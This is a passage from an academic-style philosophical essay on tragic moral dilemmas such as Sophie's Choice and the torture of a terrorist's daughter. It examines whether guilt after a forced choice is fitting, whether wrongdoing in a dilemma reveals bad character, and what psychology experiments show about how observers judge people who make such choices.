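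Most people would probably agree about all three cases. If so, the residue argument applies to far fewer conflicts than its supporters hoped. Doctors, for example, often cannot treat every patient at once, and it would be strange if the best of them felt guilty each time.

Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, also holds that a person can have real guilt feelings without believing she is guilty. Some people feel guilty for having survived when others died, or for what their group has done, and a driver may feel guilty about a child's death in an accident he could not have avoided. Greenspan thinks these feelings are really guilt, though John Rawls thought they were not.

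In *Practical Guilt* (1995), Greenspan suggests that dilemmas arise because a society's moral rules have to be simple enough to teach. "Never give up your child" is a good rule of this kind, but the people who teach it are not thinking of Sophie's guard. When the rules forbid everything a person can do, she cannot obey them, so she responds with guilt instead of action. On this view, Sophie's guilt has a purpose because it lets her stay committed to the child she could not protect. However, this explains the value of guilt better than its accuracy, so Szigeti's objection applies here too.

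Swedene's dissertation *How Should One Feel?* (2002) argues that philosophers should stop praising guilt, remorse and regret after a dilemma. It rejects three common defences of these feelings: that they show other people we are committed to the moral aim we did not act on, that a good upbringing naturally produces them, and that they reflect the wrongness of what we did. In Swedene's view, an admirable person would not feel them, because he would see that his moral role in what happened was marginal, even if his causal role was not.

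This is kind to Sophie and largely true of her. The guard set up the choice, made the threat and had the child killed. It is much less true of the politician, who gave the order to torture and would be deceiving himself if he thought his part was marginal. Swedene also includes regret, which is hard to accept because a mother can know that the guard is entirely to blame and still regret that she said the words.

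In *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, Fives (2024) tries to explain why guilt fits some of these cases and not others. Fives agrees with Williams that a moral claim does not disappear just because a weightier one conflicts with it, but thinks Williams never explained when a defeated reason is still binding, and so why anyone should regret not acting on it. Fives therefore distinguishes reasons that are merely defeated from reasons that are also cancelled. If a killer comes to the door looking for his victim and only a lie will help prevent the murder, the reason not to lie is cancelled, and there is nothing to regret. If I ought, on the whole, to lie to someone who deserves the truth, the reason not to lie is defeated but still binding, and I should feel guilty.

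Fives adds that opponents of dilemmas have no good argument that a defeated reason always loses its force. They rely on the principle that "ought" implies "can" together with agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. Fives, like Williams, rejects agglomeration. But rejecting it does not settle which defeated reasons keep their force. In the examples, the killer has no claim to the truth and the other person does, so perhaps a defeated reason keeps its force when someone is left with a complaint against the person who chose.

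### Wronging someone without acting wrongly

Like Eggert, Frick separates the question of how well someone has behaved from the question of whether she has wronged anybody. The first question covers her reasons as well as whether her act was permissible. The answers usually go together, but Frick argues that in tragic cases a person can behave faultlessly and still wrong somebody.

Judith Jarvis Thomson held the more common view that infringing someone's right wrongs him only if it is impermissible. Frick tests this view with two cases. In the first, which comes from Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a deadly snowstorm breaks into Feinberg's empty cabin and burns some of his furniture to keep warm. She has infringed his property rights and owes him compensation, but it would be odd for her to beg his forgiveness. In the second, someone pushes a large man off a bridge into the path of a runaway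 trolley, killing him but saving so many people on the track that pushing him is permissible. On Thomson's view, the man has not been wronged, but Frick thinks it would be grotesque to tell his relatives that there is nothing to forgive.

The difference, according to Frick, is that Feinberg could not decently have refused. If the hiker had been able to ask him, it would have been wrong of him to let her freeze for the sake of some chairs. The large man could have refused, since nobody has to agree to be thrown off a bridge. Frick therefore proposes that one person wrongs another by treating him in a certain way if:

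1. he has a right that she not treat him that way, and
2. he could permissibly and rationally have refused to let her.

The word "rationally" deals with cases such as kicking a colleague under the table to keep her awake in front of her boss. She is entitled to refuse the kick, but it would be silly to do so.

There are two reasons why it can be permissible to do something to a person and also permissible for him to refuse it. People are allowed to give their own interests extra weight. A man would have to give up his little finger to save five lives, but not his own life. Frick also thinks there is a limit to what can be morally required of anyone, however much good it would do. Agreeing to be tortured to save a city would be heroic, but nobody is required to do it.

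If an official tortures a terrorist's innocent daughter because nothing else will save Boston, he wrongs her terribly, even if he does what he ought to do. If he refuses, he acts wrongly by letting the city burn. Frick says the same about Sartre's student, assuming he has a duty to fight. His sick mother has a right to his care, and she would not be wrongly selfish to refuse to let him go, so he can do his duty only by wronging her.

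Frick distinguishes two kinds of guilt. One is about having behaved badly, and a person can feel it even if her act affected nobody else. The other, "directed" guilt, is guilt towards someone she has wronged. It comes with the thought that she has damaged their relationship and should seek forgiveness and make amends. "Relationship" here means the basic goodwill that people owe even to strangers. As an everyday example, Frick describes rushing to finish a paper and, as a result, neglecting relatives and letters and failing to mourn a friend properly. Frick feels guilty about this but doesn't think it was necessarily unjustified.

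This would explain why the official should feel guilty whatever he does. If he refuses, he should feel guilty about acting wrongly, and if he orders the torture, he should feel guilty towards the girl. The third premise of the residue argument is then false, because guilt can be fitting when a person has wronged someone without acting wrongly. Frick concludes that a situation can be tragic without being paradoxical.

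The account fits the girl better than it fits Walzer's prisoner. If the prisoner knows where the bombs are, he has a duty to reveal their location, and it is less clear that he may refuse. If he does not know, he is in the same position as the girl.

Sophie's case is harder still. Imagine that her daughter is old enough to understand the choice and could stop her mother from naming her. If Sophie would then name the boy, the daughter could save her own life, and surely she may. But if Sophie would then name nobody, both children would die, and the daughter would have brought about her brother's death without saving herself. It seems that the daughter could not permissibly stop her mother in that case, so Frick's conditions would not show that Sophie wrongs her. Whether they show this would then depend on what Sophie would have done otherwise, which is strange. Gowans's view is simpler here,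 since on his view Sophie had a responsibility to each child and failed one of them.

### Whether directed guilt is really guilt

Believers in dilemmas could say that Frick has conceded their whole case. If the official should feel guilty and ask to be forgiven, they could argue, then he did wrong, as Sayre-McCord's definition of "wrong" suggests.

Ordinary guilt normally includes the thought that one should have acted differently. Directed guilt, which is felt toward a particular person, does not have to include it. People do ask for forgiveness while believing that they would do the same again. A woman who moves her father into a nursing home because she cannot look after both him and her small children may ask him to forgive her, even though she believes she had no better choice. Her request may sound odd, and what she feels may seem less than guilt, but it would be insensitive to tell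 her that she has misunderstood what forgiveness means.

Frick also distinguishes apologising to ask for forgiveness from apologising to explain. If I miss our lunch because my mother has had a heart attack, I will apologise, but only to let you know that I did not slight you. If you solemnly forgave me, I would take it as a joke. The woman's father could forgive her in earnest, so her apology is the kind that asks for forgiveness.

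Directed guilt is therefore close enough to ordinary guilt to explain what people feel and do after a dilemma. It may even fit Walzer's politician better than Walzer's own account does, because the politician believes both that he was right to give the order and that he has done something terrible to the prisoner.

Even if Sophie's guilt shows that she wronged someone, it does not show that she is not a good person. The argument against her goodness assumes that good people do no serious wrong, which is plausible because serious wrongdoing usually shows that a person does not care enough about others or about morality. Seriously wronging someone usually shows this too, but not when the person has looked for every alternative, acted for good reasons and done what she should. If "wrong" covers this faultless wronging, we no longer have the usual reason to believe that good people never do serious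 wrong.

### Guilt as a sign of goodness

Nearly all philosophers think something would be amiss if Sophie felt nothing, though they disagree about what she should feel. Marcus would expect guilt, McConnell regret, and Hursthouse lasting pain. Frick finds Harry Truman repellent for boasting that he "never lost any sleep" over ordering the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even if the bombing was necessary to prevent a worse slaughter, which many people now deny, it killed and maimed hundreds of thousands of civilians, and a more decent man would have been tormented by that. Swedene is the exception, but only about emotions in which people judge themselves, so an admirable person could still grieve.

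Sophie's guilt counts in favour of her being good, whether or not it proves that she did wrong. She feels guilty because she loved the child and takes what happened seriously. Anyone who argues that her guilt shows she did wrong, and that her wrongdoing shows she is not good, is therefore relying on a feeling that a callous mother would not have had. Walzer makes a similar claim about politicians, though his depends on their really having done wrong.

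Greenspan (1994), in *Guilt and Virtue*, also separates a person's character from her record of moral action. Greenspan argues that even a perfectly virtuous person would seem to need to feel guilty after a dilemma. Greenspan also justifies guilt differently from the blame we direct at other people, so Sophie could be right to feel guilty even though nobody else would be right to blame her. People often understand why a friend cannot forgive herself, and even respect her for it, without thinking that there is anything for them to forgive.

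Guilt is still only evidence, and not always good evidence. A person may feel guilty because she was brought up to feel guilty about everything, or because others keep telling her she should. The absence of guilt can also mislead us. Frick leaves open whether it is a fault not to feel guilty, or whether it is enough to recognise that one has wronged someone, since most people who recognise this will also feel guilty. But some people feel numb for years after something terrible, and a mother who can say exactly what she did and whom she lost, but cannot feel anything about it, has not stopped caring about her child.

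## What a forced choice shows about a person's character

Suppose Sophie did something seriously wrong, as many people who believe in genuine moral dilemmas think. That alone doesn't show that she is not a good person. We often draw that conclusion from wrongdoing, usually with good reason, because we learn what people are like by watching what they do.

Suppose a hundred people, ninety of them honest, each get a chance to cheat without anyone noticing. If nine of the honest people and eight of the other ten cheat, then nine of the seventeen who cheat are honest. Learning that a particular person cheated should therefore lower confidence in her honesty from 90 per cent to about 53 per cent.

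Now imagine a hundred mothers, ninety of them good, who each face Sophie's guard. If every option is wrong, all hundred do wrong, and ninety of the hundred wrongdoers are good. Learning that one of these mothers did wrong gives us no reason to be less confident that she is good. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the general result. Let G mean that a person is good, and W that she does serious wrong:

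P(G | W) / P(not G | W) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(W | G) / P(W | not G)]

To find the odds that she is good, given that she did wrong, we multiply the odds before we knew what she did by a ratio: the probability that a good person would do wrong in her situation, divided by the probability that someone who isn't good would. In a genuine dilemma everyone does wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same.

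Most people seem to reason in much the same way without the mathematics. *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro, 2012) summarises psychological research since the 1960s on how observers explain behaviour. When the situation is enough to explain what someone did, observers treat the act as uninformative about her character. This fits well with Williston's view that a person can do wrong in a dilemma without any failure of character.

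The argument covers only the fact that she did wrong. Good and bad people may still differ in which wrong they choose and how they go about it. A cruel politician is presumably more willing than a kind one to order torture, so the order could be some evidence of cruelty even if it was the right decision. Naming a child is much weaker evidence about a mother's character, since a loving mother might name one to save the other or be unable to speak.

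### Dispositions and states of mind

All this assumes that goodness is a lasting trait, which we infer from what people do. Aristotle thought of virtue this way. He held that a virtuous person would never do anything hateful or base, and that an act is brave or generous only if it comes from "a firm and unchangeable character". The rival view holds that single acts can be virtuous or vicious by themselves. If that view is right, Sophie's friends cannot defend what she did just by pointing to the rest of her life.

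Hurka (2006), in *Virtuous act, virtuous dispositions*, uses everyday examples to defend the rival view that an act can be virtuous without coming from a settled disposition. If a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades, no military committee would wait to learn whether he had a settled tendency to do such things before giving him a medal for bravery. If a friend who has never helped a homeless person before gives $20 to one out of real concern, we can call the act uncharacteristically generous without contradicting ourselves.

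Aristotle's followers may reply that acts out of character tend to be shallow. The friend, for example, may have given the money only because of the expression on the stranger's face. Hurka answers that a timid soldier can still care enough about his comrades to die for them. If the depth and strength of his motive are what matter, they matter when he acts, whether or not he has felt that motive before.

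On Hurka's account, how virtuous an act is depends on the desire behind it, not on its effects or on whether it conforms to duty. A person can therefore do the right thing without acting virtuously, as when someone gives money only to impress a companion. It should also be possible to act virtuously while doing wrong. If Sophie did wrong by naming one child, but did it because she was desperate to save the other, her act was still loving.

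On Hurka's view, someone with an excellent character can also act viciously. Suppose a mother who has always been fair to her children names, out of irritation, the one who annoyed her that morning. Hurka could call this a vicious act even though it was out of character. Someone who thinks only acts from a settled trait can be virtuous or vicious would have to say it wasn't vicious, which is hard to believe. But one spiteful moment would not make her a bad person on either view, because we judge people, as opposed to acts, by what they are like over time.

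### A threshold instead of an ideal

Curzer (2015) argues in *Against Idealization in Virtue Ethics* that a person can be virtuous without a perfect record. If virtue required one, nobody would be virtuous, which conflicts with how we think about the people we know. We call a man courageous and temperate while seeing that he could improve. We can also tell a good chair from a bad one without knowing what a perfect chair would look like.

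Curzer treats a virtue as a package of dispositions to notice, feel, want, reason, choose and act in certain ways, and proposes a threshold for having it: a person must reliably do each of these things well enough. Curzer concludes that people who act wrongly only very rarely are still virtuous. On this view, a person forced to do wrong once in her life would still be virtuous.

Counting wrongs is too lenient by itself, since a man who murders his business partner and otherwise lives blamelessly for fifty years has also acted wrongly very rarely. But Curzer sets a threshold for every part of virtue, so he can say that a man who would kill for money falls far short in his desires and reasoning. This is also a better way to defend Sophie. She is still good because she noticed, felt and wanted what a good mother would, not because she did only one terrible thing.

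On Curzer's account, people who break down under pressure may also still be virtuous. He thinks heroic virtue includes a disposition to act well in circumstances so bad that acting badly would be excusable. If ordinary virtue required this too, we could not distinguish it from heroic virtue. Suppose a mother cannot bring herself to choose between her two children and loses both. Even if she had a duty to save one of them, she may have lacked only heroic virtue.

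Ideals can also do harm. Curzer says that people who cannot live up to an ideal may stop trying to be good, and that abusers use ideals to convince their victims that they are failures. A survivor of a choice like Sophie's could convince herself of the same thing by comparing what she did with what a perfect mother would have done. But if a perfect mother would have saved both children, no mother in that camp could have been perfect.

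### Whether anyone is securely good

The stronger version of the argument against goodness applies even to people who have never faced a dilemma:

1. Anyone might face a genuine moral dilemma through no fault of her own.
2. Anyone who faced one would do serious wrong.
3. A good person does no serious wrong.
4. So anyone who is good might stop being good through no fault of her own.

If genuine dilemmas exist, the first premise is hard to deny, because nobody can make sure that she never meets someone like the guard in *Sophie's Choice*.

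If being good means being flawless, the argument succeeds, because a dilemma could spoil anyone's perfect record at any time. But that risk doesn't mean that anyone's character is weak. A truck could hit someone tomorrow who has never broken a bone, and we don't conclude from this that her bones are weak.

If a good person is a virtuous one, the third premise is true only of wrongs that she could have avoided. Virtue is a disposition to respond well, and it is no weaker because in some situations nobody could respond well. We don't call a doctor incompetent because some diseases have no cure. Anyone would do wrong if all their options were wrong, so the fact that a virtuous person would too can hardly be a defect in her virtue.

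Virtuous people have better reasons to feel insecure than the possibility of a dilemma. Many of us might do something terrible under enough pressure, like Nagel's emigrant, who might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany, and we cannot easily tell who would. But such an officer has a decent option and does not take it, so his example suggests that some people are less good than they seem, not that a dilemma could make a good person bad.

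Some social psychologists, known as situationists, deny that most people have stable traits. They think that trivial features of a situation influence much of what we do. If they are right and virtue has to be a stable trait, few people are virtuous. Hurka points out that his own view is compatible with situationism. If people help a stranger out of real concern in one situation but not in a slightly different one, their help in the first is still generous. However, a person whose generosity depended on such details could not rely on being generous tomorrow, so Hurka's view allows for virtuous acts without making anyone's goodness more secure.

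The argument is weakest if being a good person only means being a decent one who faces up to the wrong she does. A dilemma can force someone to do wrong, but it doesn't force her to lie about it afterwards or to ignore the people she hurt. A terrible experience may leave her too damaged to face what she did, but the harm comes from the trauma, which could just as easily follow a choice that wasn't wrong.

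### What a person can still do well or badly

A person whose options are all wrong still has many decisions to make, and these are better evidence of her character than the fact that she did wrong.

Whether a person looks for another way out shows something about their character. Before he orders torture, Walzer's politician can ask whether the police could clear the apartment buildings, whether another prisoner would talk, and how sure his officials are that this man knows anything. If he never asks, he shows that he does not much mind having someone tortured. It would be absurd to criticise Sophie for failing to think of an escape, because she has only moments and a guard standing over her, while the politician has hours and a staff.

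Her reasons matter as well. Conklin (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Moral Appraisal*, argues that an act can be wrong and still permissible, because wrongness depends only on features of the act itself, while permissibility also depends on the agent's motives. Two politicians might give the same order to torture a prisoner, one to save the residents and the other because he hates the prisoner's people and is glad of the excuse. Conklin's account suggests that both acts are wrong but only the first is permissible.

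Many philosophers would say instead that the two orders are either both permissible or both impermissible, and that the motives reflect only on the politicians. On both views, the second politician has a worse character than the first, even though he gave the same order and saved the same people.

People can also do the same thing for the same reason in different ways. A politician may forbid his officers to hurt the prisoner more than they must and send a doctor as soon as the man talks, or he may leave it all to them. Critcher and colleagues describe several experiments in which observers took account of such differences. In one, a boy's mother suggested that he mow a neighbour's lawn, and observers praised him less if he did it grudgingly. In another, people thought better of an employee who smiled when agreeing to help a colleague than of one who grimaced. Reluctance makes a kind act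 look less kind, but in a dilemma, where every option is harmful, it usually counts in a person's favour because it makes the act look less callous.

What a person does after a forced choice is often the best evidence of her character, because nobody is forcing her any longer. A politician who had a prisoner tortured can compensate him or deny that it happened, and good politicians are likely to act very differently from bad ones. But some people have no chance to put anything right. Sophie cannot compensate a dead child, so we shouldn't hold the lack of such evidence against her.

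### Dilemmas of a person's own making

Some people face a dilemma because of something they did earlier. Aquinas, who allowed for dilemmas only after earlier wrongdoing, considers in the *Summa Theologiae* a man who is set on winning empty praise. The man sins whether he does his duty for praise or fails to do it. But Aquinas denies that the man is trapped, because he can give up the bad intention and do his duty for a better reason.

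Hursthouse describes a man who has promised marriage to two women and, however sorry he is, has to let one of them down. If leaving one would do much more harm than leaving the other, he may have a right decision to make. But it would be odd to praise him for making it, because a virtuous man would not have made both promises.

A man who deceives two women by making them conflicting promises deserves blame for the deception, even before either of them finds out. When he finally has to break one of the promises, that may be how everyone learns of the deception, but it doesn't make him any worse than he already was. He may even be a little better if he tells the woman he lets down the truth himself.

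Conklin gives a more complicated example from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Victor Frankenstein creates a living being and then rejects it. He later breaks a promise to make it a companion because he thinks he has a greater duty to protect humanity. "I did right in refusing", he says near the end of his life. Conklin thinks that we agree with Victor and pity him for the people he has lost, but also hold him partly responsible for the murders his creature commits. These judgements seem compatible, because he could have been right to refuse the companion and still have been at fault for abandoning the creature, which led to the choice in the first place.

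A person can also help cause a dilemma without being at fault for it. Blame depends on whether the earlier act was wrong and whether the person could have seen the trouble coming. The man with two fiancées acted wrongly and could have seen his dilemma coming. A mother who moved her family to the city where soldiers later arrested them helped bring about her own terrible choice, and she may never stop thinking about it, but moving there was not wrong and she could not have known what would happen.

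### How observers judge the person who chooses

Psychologists have tested how people infer someone's character from a hard choice. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports the experiment closest to Sophie's case, in which 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about a hospital director named Robert. In half the versions, Robert has one liver for two equally sick boys, five-year-old Johnny and a six-year-old. In the rest, he can save Johnny with a transplant costing $1,000,000 or spend the money on things such as equipment and salaries.

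The researchers also varied how Robert decided. He either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after a lot of thought. Participants rated him and his decision on seven-point scales, and the researchers combined several of these ratings into a measure of outrage.

When Robert had to choose between the two boys, participants' average outrage was 4.37 if he decided quickly and 3.18 if he decided slowly. They were also readier to punish him for a quick decision. Which boy he saved made almost no difference, with average outrage of 3.72 when he saved Johnny and 3.81 when he saved the other boy. Since the boys were equally sick, thinking longer was unlikely to reveal a reason to prefer one of them, but participants probably saw it as a sign that Robert took both lives seriously.

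When the choice was between Johnny and money, thinking longer had the opposite effect. Outrage averaged 4.48 if Robert decided slowly and 3.23 if he decided quickly. It was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital. Tetlock and colleagues argued that even considering trading a child's life for money is taboo, so the longer someone considers it, the worse he seems.

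Critcher and colleagues doubted that result. They think a quick decision makes a person look certain, which suggests that one of her motives was much stronger than the others. If so, deciding quickly should make a good choice look better and a bad choice look worse. In their first test, 119 people read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Participants thought better of the man who decided quickly when both men returned the money, and worse of him when both kept it.

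In their second experiment, 553 students read about Pamela, a struggling mother whose rich employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects that his interest in the boy is unhealthy. When she accepted, students judged her more harshly if she took three seconds to decide than if she took three days. When she refused, they thought slightly better of her for deciding in three seconds, but this difference was not statistically reliable.

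Critcher and colleagues then repeated part of the hospital study with 181 students, using the version in which Robert lets Johnny die and the hospital keeps the money. The students were more willing to punish him if he decided quickly (an average of 4.15 on a nine-point scale) than if he decided slowly (3.39). Tetlock and colleagues had found the opposite. Another version with two directors, one quick and one slow, also went against the earlier result, so observers probably don't always condemn a person for hesitating over a taboo choice.

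They did not retest the choice between two boys, and they say that their theory does not cover dilemmas in which it is unclear what is right. But their idea about motives suggests an explanation. Hesitation suggests that something bad tempted the person when one option is plainly right, but that she cared about both children when each option means abandoning one. The original finding would fit this explanation, but it needs its own replication, especially since Tetlock and colleagues varied how easy Robert found the decision and how long he took together, so participants may have disliked him for finding it easy rather than for being quick.

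Observers also judge a person's character by which option the person favours. In *When it takes a bad person to do the right thing* (2013), Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum found that people who refuse to sacrifice one person for the sake of several others strike observers as more empathic and better in character than people who accept the sacrifice.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked whether observers would also trust such people more. Their participants read what someone else had said about pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five workers. They then played a game in which they could pass some of their money to that person. The experimenters multiplied the amount passed, and the other person chose how much to return.

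In a version with real money and 144 participants, people passed on 59 per cent of their money to a partner who had rejected pushing the man, and 40 per cent to one who had approved of it. Participants who would themselves have pushed the man showed no preference between the two, so people were not just favouring partners who agreed with them. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry on the study in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and counts it as successful.

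The preference depends on how the one person dies. In a later experiment with 740 participants, Everett and colleagues compared the footbridge case with one in which someone can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker instead of five. Among participants who read about the footbridge, 70 per cent preferred to play with someone who rejected the sacrifice, while 64 per cent of those who read about the diversion preferred someone who approved of it. The researchers suggest that people distrust those willing to use a person as a mere tool, as the man who pushes the stranger does.

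In another experiment, with 292 participants, people judged their partner less harshly for approving of pushing the man if they learned that he had found the decision very difficult rather than easy. However, they did not trust him with significantly more money. So a politician who agonises before ordering torture may improve people's opinion of his character without gaining their trust.

Trust and moral approval again differed when 145 participants read about a trapped soldier who begs his commander not to leave him for the enemy to torture to death. The commander cannot free him but could kill him first. Participants passed on more money to a partner who thought the commander should kill the soldier than to one who thought he should not (64 per cent versus 51), but they rated the partner who opposed the killing as more moral.

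### Whether observers judge correctly

These experiments show how people infer character, but they don't test whether those inferences are correct. A participant who passes more money to a partner who would not push the man expects to get more back, but she may not. Her inference is sound only if people who would refuse to push are more trustworthy than people who would push. The partners had also only given an opinion about an imaginary case, which may be a poor guide to what they would do on a real bridge.

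In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway reports that people with psychopathic traits are more likely than others to accept sacrificing one person to save several. But other people accept the sacrifice because they have thought hard about how to save the most lives, so the choice alone doesn't show whether someone is callous or concerned for others.

To separate aversion to harm from concern for outcomes, researchers also use cases in which harming someone does not lead to a better outcome. People with psychopathic traits are less averse than others to causing harm, but also less concerned about achieving the best outcome. People who care deeply about being moral tend to be strongly averse to harm and strongly concerned about outcomes, so they feel pulled in both directions. Most of these differences disappear if researchers look only at the standard cases,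 in which harming one person always saves more people.

Walzer's politician could have ordered the prisoner's torture out of cruelty or out of concern for the residents. We would learn more about his character if we knew whether he would have given the order had the bombs been harmless, or had the prisoner probably known nothing. A cruel man might still have given it, but a man who cared only about saving the residents would not. Kahane adds that being willing to push someone off a bridge is little evidence of whether a person would give up their own money or life for others, which most of us would count as a better sign of goodness.

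None of these experiments involved a person forced by someone else to decide at once, as Sophie was by the guard. Critcher and colleagues speculate that observers might either excuse such a person because of the pressure or think that her instant answer reveals what she really wanted, before she had time to hide it. The second reaction would be cruel to a mother in Sophie's position, who may well believe that she named the child she loved less. It is also a bad inference, because a terrified person might say whichever name she had spoken last, or the name of the child standing further away, regardless of which child she loved more.
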